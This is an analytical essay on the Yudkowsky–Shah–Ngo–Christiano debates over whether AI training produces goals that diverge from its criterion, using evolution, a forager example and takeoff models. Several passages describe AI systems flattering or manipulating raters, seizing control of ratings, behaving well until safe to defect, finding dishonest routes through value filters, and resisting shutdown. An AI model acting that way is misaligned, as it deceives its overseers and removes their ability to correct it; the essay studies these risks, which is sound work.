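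Shah began to suspect that he and Yudkowsky trusted different kinds of argument. An argument about *what you're selecting for* starts from what the training rewards. For example, if a teacher rewards correct answers, we expect the students to know the subject. An argument about *internal mechanisms* starts from how the answers are produced. If the students have memorized last year's exam, they will do badly on a new one. Shah granted that with perfect knowledge, the argument from mechanisms is always better. He was asking which kind to trust more, given how little people knew about the mechanisms at the time.

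Yudkowsky answered that a forecast based on any consistent story about mechanisms will be less optimistic than one made by "freely combining surface desiderata". He compared optimists to alchemists who want a metal as shiny as gold, as hard as steel and able to heal itself like flesh. Shah added a note for readers that an argument about selection isn't the same as a wish list, though he expected the two to look alike to Yudkowsky.

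The human case counts against both kinds of argument. Someone who knew only that selection favored fitness might have predicted creatures that want to be fit, and would have been wrong. But Yudkowsky had just said that he couldn't have predicted humans in advance either. He knew the mechanism from looking at the result. In 2021 nobody could look inside a future AI, so he could be right that mechanisms matter more and still guess poorly what they would be.

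Shah's last message that day contained his sharpest complaint. Whenever he asked why an AI would have misaligned goals, he often got a description of its powerful reasoning, followed by the observation that such reasoning would kill people "given a misaligned goal". He called this circular. He then listed four arguments that would at least answer the question, without saying that he agreed with them:

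- Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are aligned with ours.
- The feedback people give is unlikely to express the right goal, and even small errors are fatal.
- Good feedback is still compatible with many bad goals, since an AI might behave well until it can safely stop.
- Humans, the one example of an intelligence with strategic awareness, are misaligned relative to what created them.

The complaint is fair about the Goomba example, which illustrates what a system does once it has a goal but doesn't explain where the goal came from. Soares's answer of 7 November never assumes a bad goal, so the complaint doesn't apply to it.

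### The Moon rockets

Yudkowsky had run out of energy, and the conversation stopped there. Later he read it over and was unhappy that the series would end on "an unanswered major question", so he wrote a reply.

Its first part is close to the last item on Shah's list, where he restated the argument from evolution. In that argument, a mind learns goals that correlate with the criterion during training, but its reasoning later generalizes much further than that correlation does. His example was humans, who "one day started building Moon rockets" without seeming to care very much about maximizing their genetic fitness.

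The rockets illustrate both halves of the claim. Natural selection had never acted on the ability to build rockets, so that ability must have carried over from something else. The engineers could have put the same effort into spreading their genes if they had wanted to.

The human case illustrates how goals can diverge from the criterion a process selects for, which Shah had never denied. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how often this happens, and a single case is weak evidence about that. Suppose, using figures neither man gave, that on one view a process like evolution or AI training has a 95% chance of producing a powerful mind whose goals diverge from the criterion, while on another the chance is 50%. Finding that humans diverged is 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9 times as likely on the first view as on the second. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should now give the first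 a probability of about 66%. Even this estimate favors Yudkowsky, because it treats natural selection and gradient descent as the same kind of process. If they differ in some way that affects goals, the human case is weaker evidence.

A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* separated the claims in a similar way, saying that evolution shows a system will not necessarily want what its training rewarded, and that almost nobody claims such a system could never want it. The commenter declined to say how likely a catastrophic mismatch is for learning algorithms in general, but guessed perhaps 50% for the kind they expected people to use, and thought Soares would say over 90%.

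To show that this outcome is likely and not just possible, one would need to know that training often fails to distinguish the intended goal from similar ones. Soares's asymmetry is an argument for that. One would also need a reason to think that gradient descent finds the wrong goals first. Yudkowsky's remark that hill-climbing takes wins in the order it finds them gives some support, but selection and gradient descent may find them in different orders. Finally, the new conditions would have to make the goals differ greatly, since a small difference might do little harm. Researchers could test all of this by training many systems in different ways and counting how often the outcome occurs, which nobody can do with human evolution.

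Yudkowsky also had a more general reason for pessimism, which he had explained on 7 November. Shah had suggested, while calling it an uharitable reading, that Yudkowsky and Soares assume the worst will happen whenever nobody has an ironclad argument for safety. Yudkowsky replied that the strains and temperatures in a rocket are so large compared with what the materials can bear that it explodes unless its makers constrain every part of it, and often even then. People imagine that something special has to go wrong first, he said, and the makers' mistakes don't make the rocket work better than planned. Soares guessed that the other side would say many things do work out easily and people stop noticing them. Shah was asking whether AI is like a rocket in this respect, so the comparison explains Yudkowsky's confidence better than it justifies it.

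### A forager with a sweet tooth

Yudkowsky had used food as an example long before 2021, in his essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. He described human taste buds as an adaptation to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, which people now use in a world of cheap chocolate. Such an adaptation can go wrong in a new environment without any loss of skill.

A forager always picks the sweetest food she can find. The criterion, which she knows nothing about, is nutrition.

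| Food | Sugar | Nutrition |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 8 | 9 |
| Tubers | 4 | 6 |
| Leaves | 1 | 3 |
| Ice cream (new) | 10 | 2 |

Before ice cream exists, she might have to choose between fruit and tubers, fruit and leaves, tubers and leaves, or among all three. In every case, the sweetest food is also the most nutritious. An observer couldn't tell her apart from a forager who cares only about nutrition, and a process that scored both on nutrition would score them equally.

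Then ice cream arrives. She finds it and picks it, getting 10 units of sugar out of a possible 10, so she is as good as ever at what she does. But her nutrition falls from 9 to 2, although the fruit is still there. Being more capable makes things worse. If she comes across ice cream on one day in ten, her nutrition averages 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. If she learns to make it herself and has it every day, the average is 2. (Pope, who also writes about ice cream, objects that real people learn to like it by eating it, whereas this forager follows a fixed rule.)

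The example proves less than it may seem to, because the result depends on the last row of the table. If the new food had been a sweet porridge with 10 for sugar and 10 for nutrition, the same rule would have made her healthier. The first three foods show only that her training could not determine the result, and Shah accepted that.

Still, there is a reason to expect ice cream more often than porridge. If 20 new foods appear and their sweetness is unrelated to their nutritional value, the sweetest has only a 1 in 20 chance of also being the most nutritious, and that chance shrinks as the number of options grows. On average, the sweetest will be no more nutritious than the rest. A strong link between sugar and nutrition would improve the odds, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on the link between a system's goals and the training criterion weakening once the system starts inventing its own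 options. With food, the link did weaken, because manufacturers can add sugar to anything.

### Have humans abandoned fitness?

The Moon rockets are evidence for Yudkowsky's view only if human goals diverged from inclusive genetic fitness. Several people disputed that divergence after the conversations, often with different claims in mind.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares tried to separate the claims. The first, which he hoped nobody would dispute, is that people don't literally optimize for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. He asked readers to imagine two offers. One is to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does the same job for their fitness more efficiently. The other is to kill them and use their atoms to build a machine that spreads their genes as effectively as possible. A fitness maximizer should find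 the second offer wonderful, but most people would find it horrible.

One weakness of these thought experiments is that a clever fitness maximizer might also say no to the second offer, because in most societies a person who openly welcomed it would have trouble finding a partner. But readers can consult their own feelings in private, and few will find that they secretly want to maximize their genetic fitness. One reader added that evolutionary psychologists have rejected fitness maximization as a description of how minds work since Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's work in the late 1980s. They instead describe adaptations that respond to food, mates, children and relatives, which used to correlate with fitness.

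The first claim also depends on what counts as maximizing. *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a rebuttal to Soares that its author later marked as out of date, counts anyone making their best attempt at a target as a maximizer, even if they are mediocre at it and rely on proxies. Under a definition that loose, the forager maximizes nutrition until she reaches for the ice cream, so calling her a maximizer no longer helps predict what she will do next.

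Soares's second claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about fitness, the future would not be very good. He admits that this claim is more open to argument. One objection is that people care about their children, which seems close enough to caring about fitness. He replies that parents would still love children who gave up their genomes and moved onto silicon. Loving children and passing on genes used to go together, but new technology can separate them.

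#### Contraception and infanticide

In the passage from *AGI Ruin* about farming and contraception, Yudkowsky treated the break with fitness as recent.

Kaj Sotala challenged this history in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). People have long limited the number of their children, even if contraception is recent. Sotala cites *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. Babies need years of care to survive, so a desire for sex could never have been enough, and parents also needed a desire to keep their children. That desire has always competed with others, and it has tended to produce small families among foragers, for whom children are a burden, and large ones among farmers,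 who can put them to work. Sotala also cites a 2022 study in which 78% of the people asked either had children or wanted them.

The findings about foragers are good evidence against a simple story in which people only ever wanted sex and then invented the condom, but they don't show that foragers wanted fitness. A mother who can't carry two small children on the move may raise more survivors by keeping one, so the same choice could raise her fitness in the forest and lower it in a rich city. The commenter who wrote the longest reply to Sotala made a similar point. Humans still have their old drives, but acting on them now has different consequences.

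#### What selection selects for

Sotala's deeper objection is that fitness was never the target. He imagines breeding 100 moths to be lighter in color, which depends on a gene with a light version and a dark one. The moths carry 120 copies of the light version and 80 of the dark. The breeder lets all the light moths reproduce, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and each moth that reproduces contributes 100 copies to the next generation. The light version ends up with 5,400 copies and the dark one with 2,600, so their fitnesses are 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45 and 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5. The breeder was selecting for light color, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly.

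Sotala argues that selection in nature comes from conditions such as bird predation and soot rather than from a breeder, and that the traits it favors keep changing. English moths became darker when factories blackened the cities and lighter again when the air improved. Humans were selected for caring about their offspring, for sexual jealousy and for many other traits, and they still have them. If this is the right comparison, an AI trained on one constant criterion might keep to it even more reliably than people keep to the criteria they were selected for.

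The same commenter replied that nature doesn't favor colors at random. Dark moths spread because they survived and reproduced better, so survival and reproduction explain both changes of direction, while "selection for darkness" explains only one. The commenter compared this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A tactic that beats weak opponents early in training may stop being rewarded later, but winning remains the criterion throughout. Sotala answered that AlphaGo's training always pushed it towards the same kind of board position, one in which it has won, while selection gave humans a mixture of aims, from making art to having children.

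The commenter has the stronger argument about moths, and Sotala makes a good point about AI. An AI lab can directly reward what it wants and keep rewarding it, whereas natural selection had no way to reward an ancestor for understanding fitness. But the forager also faced one constant criterion, nutrition, and she still learned something else.

During this exchange Sotala noticed that he had run two arguments together. He accepts the weaker one, which is that a behavior persists even when it no longer has the effect that made selection favor it, so engineers can't count on an AI's trained goal continuing to work as intended in new conditions. He rejects the stronger one, which is that humans now do things completely divorced from fitness, so an AI will probably stray from its training until its behavior is unrecognizable. The commenter answered that only the weaker argument was needed. Shah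 had drawn nearly the same distinction in 2021, between what could go wrong and what almost certainly would, and he didn't think the mere possibility of failure was enough to justify Yudkowsky's confidence.

#### Counting humans

Jacob Cannell argues from results in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). If an ordinary species of great ape scores 1, he estimates that humans score more than 10,000. He says Soares is mistaken to inspect the design and ignore the score. If intelligence tended to turn against the genes that built it, Cannell would expect to find the ruins of earlier clever species that had stopped breeding, such as cities built by ancient relatives of the elephant. Archaeologists have found none, but one respondent pointed out that this may only mean such intelligence is rare. Cannell also concedes that nobody would be here to look if our own species had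 failed.

His most persistent critic, a pseudonymous writer called TekhneMakre, objected that selection favors genes for becoming more common relative to their rivals, not for large numbers as such. Suppose half of a population of 100 carry a certain gene. Carriers would normally leave 1.1 offspring each and the others 1.0, but the gene's presence lowers both figures by 0.1. The 50 carriers then leave 50 offspring and the other 50 leave 45, so the gene's share rises from 50% to almost 53% while the population shrinks from 100 to 95. Sotala's essay has a similar example from a textbook, in which bushes evolve trunks and shade out their neighbors until the whole population consists of trees that bear less fruit than the bushes did.

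Cannell answered that selection also operates on larger groups, and that the exact measure doesn't matter for his purposes. The catastrophe people fear from AI is human extinction, which would be a score of zero, and humans are far above zero on any reasonable measure of evolutionary success.

The two continued in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, where TekhneMakre gave a better reason for not relying on the numbers. He argued that people develop technology for their own purposes and become powerful, and that for a while a powerful species also has more descendants. To learn what people want, one has to look at what they do when they no longer need the same things that their genes "need". Few men are eager to donate sperm, and many couples who could easily raise a child avoid having one. Cannell replied that some men go to extraordinary lengths to donate, even committing crimes, and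 that in most species a large share of individuals fail to reproduce anyway. TekhneMakre thought there were very few such men, and that even Elon Musk didn't count because he could have far more children if he really tried.

They also disagreed about whether the future counts as evidence. TekhneMakre hopes that humans will one day stop depending on DNA, and took such hopes as evidence of what people want now. Cannell objected that nobody can use a predicted disaster as evidence that disasters are likely. He is right about predictions, but a hope that someone already has is a fact about the present. It is still uncertain whether people will act on that hope and what would happen if they did.

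Whether that result would be a failure depends on how one describes the criterion. The commenter who had separated "possible" from "likely" noted that evolution up to now looks exactly like a process that rewards copies of DNA molecules, and just as much like one that rewards copies of the information in DNA, in any material. If people move their minds onto computers and take that information with them, they will score zero on the first description and perhaps very highly on the second. By the end of the dialogue, Cannell hadn't persuaded TekhneMakre that humans were a success, but TekhneMakre had come to doubt that evolution has goals for humans to be misaligned with. He had decided that evolution, which doesn't plan ahead, isn't the sort of thing that can have a utility function.

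Soares had already agreed that evolution can't want anything, but this didn't reassure him. He wrote that if evolution could complain that humans had got its wishes wrong, we wouldn't particularly care, and that an AI might feel the same about us. Byrnes avoids the problem by replacing evolution with a designer who does have wishes. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a demigod called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. She gives them sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to injury, tests them in Africa and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Sotala could tell her that humans still have all the drives she gave them, and Cannell could point to the size of the population. Byrnes thinks she would still be astonished, and that whether she would also be pleased depends on details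 of her wishes that the story leaves open.

Byrnes acknowledges that engineers have an advantage over Ev. She stayed away for 100,000 years, while engineers can watch an AI as it works, test it and correct it. He thinks this makes a big difference if people can keep up with what the AI is discovering, but he doubts they will.

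## Aiming at a concept the system already has

Natural selection had fewer options than Byrnes's demigod. It could not have made early humans want inclusive genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until the twentieth century. A language model has already been trained on countless uses of the word "honest" before its developers start training it to be honest. If training can give a system goals based on concepts it already has, human evolution may be a poor guide to what an AI will want. People who make this objection can accept that humans don't pursue fitness and still expect AI to turn out differently.

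### Obedience and the survival instinct

Ngo raised the objection near the end of the 5 September session in Ngo and Yudkowsky. He had suggested that a mind could just as plausibly have the rough goal of obedience as the goal of maximizing paperclips, the stock example of a pointless AI goal. If engineers trained an agent on a lot of data that roughly rewarded obedience, he expected obedience to constrain it about as strongly as the survival instinct constrains people. People often act against that instinct, but he thought a constraint that strong would be "a pretty good starting point".

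Yudkowsky asked if Ngo meant as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximize inclusive genetic fitness. He was joking, since humans have no such instinct. Ngo replied that our ancestors couldn't understand fitness or how to achieve it, so it made sense that selection hadn't pointed them directly at it. Yudkowsky answered that even so, optimizing really hard on something gets you "contextual correlates to it, not the thing you optimized on". He allowed for an exception if gradient descent works very differently from a search over genes, and admitted that it does.

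Yudkowsky's answer repeats the rule he drew from human evolution, but Ngo had just suggested that human evolution might have followed that rule because our ancestors lacked the concept of fitness. If that is why humans don't want fitness, human evolution isn't evidence about what happens when a system already has the relevant concept. Yudkowsky needed a separate argument that training will find correlates anyway.

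Ngo then asked about one correlate, doing whatever earns a high rating from people instead of what they want. Yudkowsky didn't take this up that day. He said that training a system to pursue paperclips would be much easier than training it to obey. In his comparison, a hunter-gatherer with a simple goal can work out the complicated behavior that a complicated world requires, while a book of regulations meant to produce the same results would need a separate rule for every circumstance and become unmanageably long.

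Ngo agreed, but he meant that an agent could judge its actions by a high-level idea such as obedience rather than by a rule book. An agent that understands obedience can work out how to obey in a new situation, much as the hunter-gatherer works out where to find food, so the length of the rule book doesn't count against his proposal. The two planned to return to why Yudkowsky found obedience unnatural, but three days later Ngo suggested starting somewhere else.

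### What selection had to work with

A gene can only make an animal want something that its brain can detect or represent. Our ancestors could taste sugar, feel pain and recognize their own children, and people have strong feelings about all three. Children are a large part of fitness, so selection seems to have used a concept close to fitness where the ancestral brain had one. This gives Ngo some support, although parental love is still a correlate of fitness.

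The resources that thinking requires may also have mattered. One commenter on Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* pointed out that a dragonfly's brain is too small to understand fitness. A bigger brain would take up space and energy, so the dragonfly is fitter without one. The commenter saw a similar problem for a human who explicitly maximized fitness. By contrast, a concept of honesty helps a language model predict text, so the model acquires it in pretraining, before anyone tries to make honesty one of its goals. Using the concept might still take more computation than following a shortcut such as agreeing with the user.

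Many people now understand fitness and still don't want to maximize it, which proves that a mind can understand the criterion that shaped it without adopting it. But Hamilton published the mathematics of inclusive fitness in 1964, only two or three generations ago, far too recently for selection to have attached a new motive to the idea. Nobody has observed a species that understood fitness while selection was forming its drives. AI companies work in the opposite order. Pretraining gives the system concepts, and later training shapes what it does with them.

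### Connecting concepts in the right way

On 13 November, in Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah first accepted that an AI wouldn't learn exactly the function behind people's feedback, and said he had about five contrived examples of systems that learned something else. He then reconsidered, because an advanced AI would presumably understand our concepts from pretraining. He didn't think it would be so shocking if gradient descent "hooks up those concepts in the right way", though the result might be inexact, with errors too small to matter much. He didn't predict this for GPT-3, which he thought lacked the relevant concepts. He added that his optimism had more to do with his doubts about the case against corrigibility than with this argument.

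A week earlier, he had mentioned a related response to the worry that human values are too complicated to specify. The response was that a superintelligence will certainly know about them, so pointing at them "shouldn't take that many more bits". A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a model has a million concepts, picking out one takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. A person who says which of two of the model's replies is better provides at most one bit, so 20 well-chosen comparisons could in principle be enough. Explaining honesty to a system that had no such concept would take far more.

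However, the million concepts may include both "honest" and "seems honest to the person giving the rating". If both concepts favor the same reply in every pair that people compare, even a billion comparisons provide no bits about which one the model has learned to follow. Pretraining makes both the right concept and similar, unintended ones easy to reach.

Soares accepted part of Shah's idea. He said MIRI had long planned to ask an AI for help with a hard-to-name concept rather than give it a list of good things. But he thought this left the larger problem of "how do you point powerful cognition in any direction at all".

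### Understanding without caring

Shah had asked whether Soares, with enhanced intelligence, could help an alien civilization improve its world while accepting its corrections. Soares said he could but wouldn't be motivated to. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Babyeaters, fictional aliens who eat babies. He said he understood what it would mean to serve them corrigibly, and would do it if some outside power offered him a large enough bribe. Otherwise he wouldn't want to, because he would rather they didn't eat babies.

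Shah concluded that the danger comes from the planner's motives, and asked why it seemed so impossible to build a planner with good motives. Soares replied that aiming a powerful optimizer is the hard part. He would consider the problem mostly solved if someone gave him a system that only produced plans for corrigibly achieving a given goal.

The Babyeaters illustrate the difference between knowing and caring, but they aren't evidence that training can't turn knowing into caring. Yudkowsky cared about babies long before he imagined the aliens, and nobody has tried to train him to serve the aliens. Whether an AI is in a similar position depends on the goals it already has when its makers begin teaching it to be helpful. A network that has only learned to predict text may have few goals that would interfere. The scaled-up MuZero in Yudkowsky's story has spent a long time winning video games,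 so it might keep its old goals and learn that helpful behavior serves them.

### When people rate the wrong thing

Yudkowsky also replied that even an AI that learned exactly the function people use to give feedback would be fatal once it became superintelligent. He made this point in passing on 13 November and explained it in his closing follow-up to Shah, as the second of his two classes of reasons.

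Suppose people watch videos or read descriptions of events and rate how desirable the events are. Their ratings are, in his words, the result of "running an error-prone human brain over this data", not a measure of how good the events really are. Brains make predictable errors, such as treating losses differently from equal gains.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters that the errors are predictable. People compare 1,000 pairs of answers and choose the worse one 50 times. One model always picks the better answer, and another picks the answer it predicts people will prefer.

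| Comparisons on which the model agrees with the raters | Errors are random slips | Errors always favor flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Model that picks the better answer | 950 | 950 |
| Model that predicts the raters | 950 | 1,000 |

Neither model can predict random errors, so those errors don't favor either model in training. If the errors follow a pattern, the model that predicts the raters' judgments gets a higher score, and collecting more ratings of the same kind only increases its advantage. Yudkowsky stressed that the AI isn't making a mistake here. If it tests a manipulation and its rating goes up, the result confirms that manipulation is part of what it was trained to achieve. A powerful enough system could also bypass people and take control of the ratings.

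This is a serious problem for the hope that an AI will learn the training criterion exactly. Such an AI would avoid the human outcome but lead to this one. Shah needs the AI to learn what people meant by their ratings, including where they rated wrongly. Yudkowsky said he had proposed something like this in about 2001, before anyone else, and had never found a reliable way to do it.

The table also suggests that how strongly a model is optimized may matter. Honesty explains 95% of the ratings. If a model already has that concept, gradient descent might find it early and only later improve the score by learning what flatters people. Moderate training would then be safer than extreme training. But a model that has read a lot about flattery might learn both at the same time.

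Shah proposed improving the ratings by giving people AI help, which could make the supervisor smarter than the system it supervised. He described a scheme called debate, in which two copies of a network answer a question and argue about their answers, and a human judge rewards the more convincing one. He admitted that an AI might hide things from the judge because it knows more about its own thinking, as a student can get away with plagiarism under a smarter teacher. He thought future research could solve this.

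Yudkowsky asked what the judge should do if each AI said that the other's plan was murderous. Shah thought that if the training generalized perfectly, there should be an argument people could follow for the right plan. Yudkowsky didn't believe in the scheme at all, mainly because he doubted that systems trained on text would learn to design anything like nanotechnology before a different kind of AI ended the world. Shah agreed that his crude version wouldn't be competitive. So they mostly argued about whether debate would arrive in time, and hardly discussed whether it would correct the judge's errors. Yudkowsky's closing argument is strong against unaided ratings, but in it he didn't return to judges who have help.

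### Hamlet and the monkeys

Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", also covers how gradient descent differs from natural selection, according to the online *Resources for Chapter 4*. One of their examples from human evolution is sucralose, a sweetener with almost no food value. Nobody who knew only that selection rewarded fitness could have predicted that people would invent it. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the human analogy shows why an AI that mostly does what its makers want during training may not do so at all once it is smarter. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, predicts that such an AI would pursue something that seems pointless to us and cause human extinction as a side effect.

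*If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, another page of the supplement, responds to the objection about concepts. It agrees that human text improves the odds of an AI caring about such concepts, but says "this doesn't help much". It compares the improvement to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with typing errors corrected, instead of the collected works of Shakespeare, which makes their chances astronomically better but still hopeless.

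The comparison works if good values consist of many parts that training has to get right separately. Suppose there are 100 parts and pretraining raises the chance of getting each one right from 1% to 90%. The chance of getting them all right rises from 1 in 10²⁰⁰ to about 1 in 38,000, which is a vast improvement but still not good enough. But if the parts belong to a single concept, and training either aims the model at that concept or doesn't, the chance of getting the whole set right could be 90%. The monkeys illustrate the first possibility but give no reason to expect it. They also get no feedback, whereas gradient descent corrects a model after every batch.

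Yudkowsky and Soares give a better reason for doubt in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* They distinguish the machinery needed to be one person from the machinery needed to predict many people. This counts against expecting pretraining alone to produce a humanlike character. But Shah was relying on later training to make the selection, and the distinction doesn't show whether that training would succeed.

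### Honesty and "schmonesty"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticized the book in an essay on AI motives that he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He revived Ngo's objection, writing that pointing human motives directly at fitness "wasn't even an option" for natural selection. He argued that AI systems have to understand helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early in their development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape what they want. He acknowledged that a system can know what a concept means without caring about it.

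Carlsmith still thought it quite plausible that AI systems will have strange motives. He spent most of the essay arguing that this need not be disastrous, because developers don't have to get the motives exactly right. He imagined one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behavior in training. If honesty keeps the first AI from seizing power, schmonesty may also keep the second from doing so. Similarly, two people can disagree about what counts as a lie in a bizarre hypothetical case and still both be trustworthy in an unusual real one.

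He accepted that slightly wrong values would ruin the future if an AI pursued them across the universe as hard as it could. But he wanted AI systems to follow instructions and reject certain actions, with honesty as a filter on their actions. A system needs a less exact concept of a cat to recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs than to produce the most catlike image possible. Tallinn had made a related point in a comment on Ngo and Yudkowsky's first session. He thought people rightly prefer agents that follow rules, because such agents are easier to reason about, and that people accept some loss of competence in return.

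A filter can also fail if the AI searches hard enough for a way through it. Suppose schmonesty wrongly accepts one dishonest plan in every 1,000. An AI that thinks of a single dishonest plan will almost certainly reject it, but one that searches through 10,000 of them for an acceptable one will find about ten. Carlsmith counted this among the biggest problems for corrigibility. He noted that it would arise even if the AI's honesty were perfectly human, since the AI might find a way to take over without lying. Part of his remedy was to restrict what an AI can do, so that it has few routes to power to find. That seems realistic for systems somewhat more capable than people, which were his main concern, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about systems that nobody could restrict in this way.

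### Evidence that would favor each side

Shah's exception for GPT-3 suggests a test. If he is right, the same feedback should produce better goals in models that understand human concepts better. Researchers could train a series of increasingly knowledgeable models on the same flawed ratings, then ask them questions where the honest answer differs from the one that would please raters. The results would favor Shah if the more knowledgeable models were more likely to answer honestly, and Yudkowsky if they were better at exploiting the raters' mistakes.

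A second experiment could test whether pretraining on the concept of honesty helps honesty carry over to new situations. One model would learn from ordinary text and another from text without any discussion of honesty, and both would then get the same training to be honest. If honesty carried over equally well in both, Ngo's explanation of why humans don't want fitness would matter much less for AI.

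Redwood's work on nonviolent text could have provided similar evidence, and Yudkowsky had hoped for specifics from it. Finding that the model had learned roughly what people mean by "nonviolence" would have supported Shah's view.

Carlsmith looked at how deployed systems had misbehaved. Some had deceived people or resisted shutdown, but mostly for recognizable reasons, such as being helpful, finishing a task or surviving. He hadn't seen a serious case of an AI going rogue to pursue a truly alien long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast. Such a case would support Yudkowsky and Soares. He also complained that people who treat an AI's strange behavior as evidence that alignment is hard often don't count good behavior as evidence that it is easy.

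Soares reasonably discounts good behavior in training, since both sides expect it. Good behavior in unfamiliar situations favors Shah's view over Yudkowsky's, because it is more likely if Shah is right. This evidence is weaker if the AI might be behaving well only because it expects someone to check. Carlsmith agreed that researchers would have to rule this out before they could trust tests of how an AI's motives generalize.

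## Chimpanzees, humans and what selection rewarded: Christiano's objection about abrupt gains

Researchers would have little time to test an AI's motives if its abilities rose as abruptly as human abilities seem to have. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about seven million years ago. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and works in much the same way, yet only humans run nuclear reactors. If AI development went like this, a laboratory might make a modest improvement to an unimpressive system and get one that could do almost anything.

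In "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), Christiano called the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a sudden rise in AI abilities. He thought it was still weak because natural selection had hardly rewarded technology or science, while AI developers aim for useful abilities throughout.

### What chimpanzees were selected for

The essay defends what Christiano calls a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That requires growth of about 19% a year. In 2021 the economy was growing by 3 or 4% a year, which doubles it in roughly twenty years, so this takeoff is slow only compared with what Yudkowsky expects. Christiano reasons that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much effect on the world.

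Chimpanzees have most of a human brain but almost none of the impact, which seems to be a counterexample to gradual progress. Christiano answers that success as a chimpanzee depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building up a culture. Selection had therefore done little to improve these abilities, so it wouldn't be surprising if a few simple changes to a chimpanzee improved them enormously. Once an ability improves fitness, selection can quickly start to favor it.

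He gives two reasons why selection might neglect something so valuable. Selection has no foresight, so it can't favor a skill for its benefit to distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain very little by passing knowledge on to the next generation, even though a group whose members all do so can dominate the planet.

AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems now and will keep wanting them. Christiano concludes that usefulness should rise fairly steadily, though abilities that nobody is aiming at may still jump. He admits that what a single training run effectively rewards can shift, much as it does in evolution, but he doesn't expect such a shift across the whole field.

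Christiano also puts a limit on how much the human case can prove. Suppose someone thinks that, even if intelligence normally improves smoothly, selection had a 50% chance of producing an abrupt rise for the reasons above. An abrupt rise is then at most twice as likely if intelligence is inherently jumpy, so seeing one should raise their belief in jumpiness from even odds to 67% at most. If the chance was only 10%, their belief could rise to 91%. Yudkowsky replied that theories that explain away the few contrary cases often don't deserve a high probability to begin with. The two disagreed about how likely selection was to produce an abrupt rise anyway, but neither gave a figure.

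### The same curve from two causes

A toy model shows how a change in reward can look like a breakthrough. Suppose the ability to make technology grows by 1 point per step as a by-product, and by 10 points per step when selection favors it directly. In the "late reward" column, selection favors climbing for the first 80 steps and technology for the last 20. In the "early reward" column, it favors technology from the start.

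| Step | Late reward | Early reward | Early reward with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 400 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 | 800 | 80 |
| 90 | 180 | 900 | 180 |
| 100 | 280 | 1,000 | 280 |

With a late reward, the ability takes 80 steps to reach 80 points and then more than triples in the next 20. With an early reward, it grows at a constant rate and passes 280 points just after step 28. Technology is equally hard to develop in both cases. This is a simplified version of Christiano's argument, including his expectation that general intelligence will appear as early as possible in AI if it is very useful, because designers will give up speed or low cost to get it.

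The last column assumes a threshold, which Christiano rejects. The process rewards technology throughout, but each step adds only 1 point until the ability reaches 80, because the parts of the mind don't yet work together. After that, each step adds 10. The numbers are the same as those for the late reward, so someone who knew only how fast humans rose couldn't tell whether the cause was a late reward or a threshold. An AI developer, however, would face a jump only if there was a threshold.

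### "Move a bump and get a lump"

Yudkowsky thought there was something like a threshold, but in his comments on the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he first conceded part of the objection. Selection hadn't optimized humans or chimpanzees for generality, so he agreed that the curve should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for it.

Yudkowsky then argued that selection works by adding genes, and that it can't have added very many on the way from something like a chimpanzee to a human. Yet humans became able to work in an enormous number of new domains, from metallurgy to nuclear physics. He concluded that there must be places in the space of possible minds where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". He took this to be a fact about how minds work, which holds whatever selection was rewarding.

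The inference is reasonable, but "Takeoff Speeds" had already allowed for simple changes with large effects. For AI, it matters whether developers find such changes early, while their systems are crude, or late, when the same change would make a powerful system overwhelming. Yudkowsky found it very plausible that AI would first become general with a design less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain, but he denied that this would give years of warning. A laboratory with an exciting result can run the same design on 100 times as much computing power, and the system might also have abilities that early humans lacked, such as writing code or doing exact arithmetic.

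He objected that the essay treated smooth progress as the default, so it needed only to show that each counterexample might not apply. Saying that evolution was different doesn't establish what will happen instead. He wanted a specific account of how much ability developers get for a given amount of work, and why the human case would fit that account. That demand is reasonable, but it applies to him too. He had a case in which a small change to brains had large effects, but he had no measurement of how ability rose along the way.

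Yudkowsky's account of human origins lends Christiano some support. He told Ngo how valuable it became for our ancestors to outwit one another, and Christiano's explanation requires this kind of change in which skills selection favored. But Yudkowsky thought selection came to favor scheming, so the ability to build reactors was still a by-product after the change.

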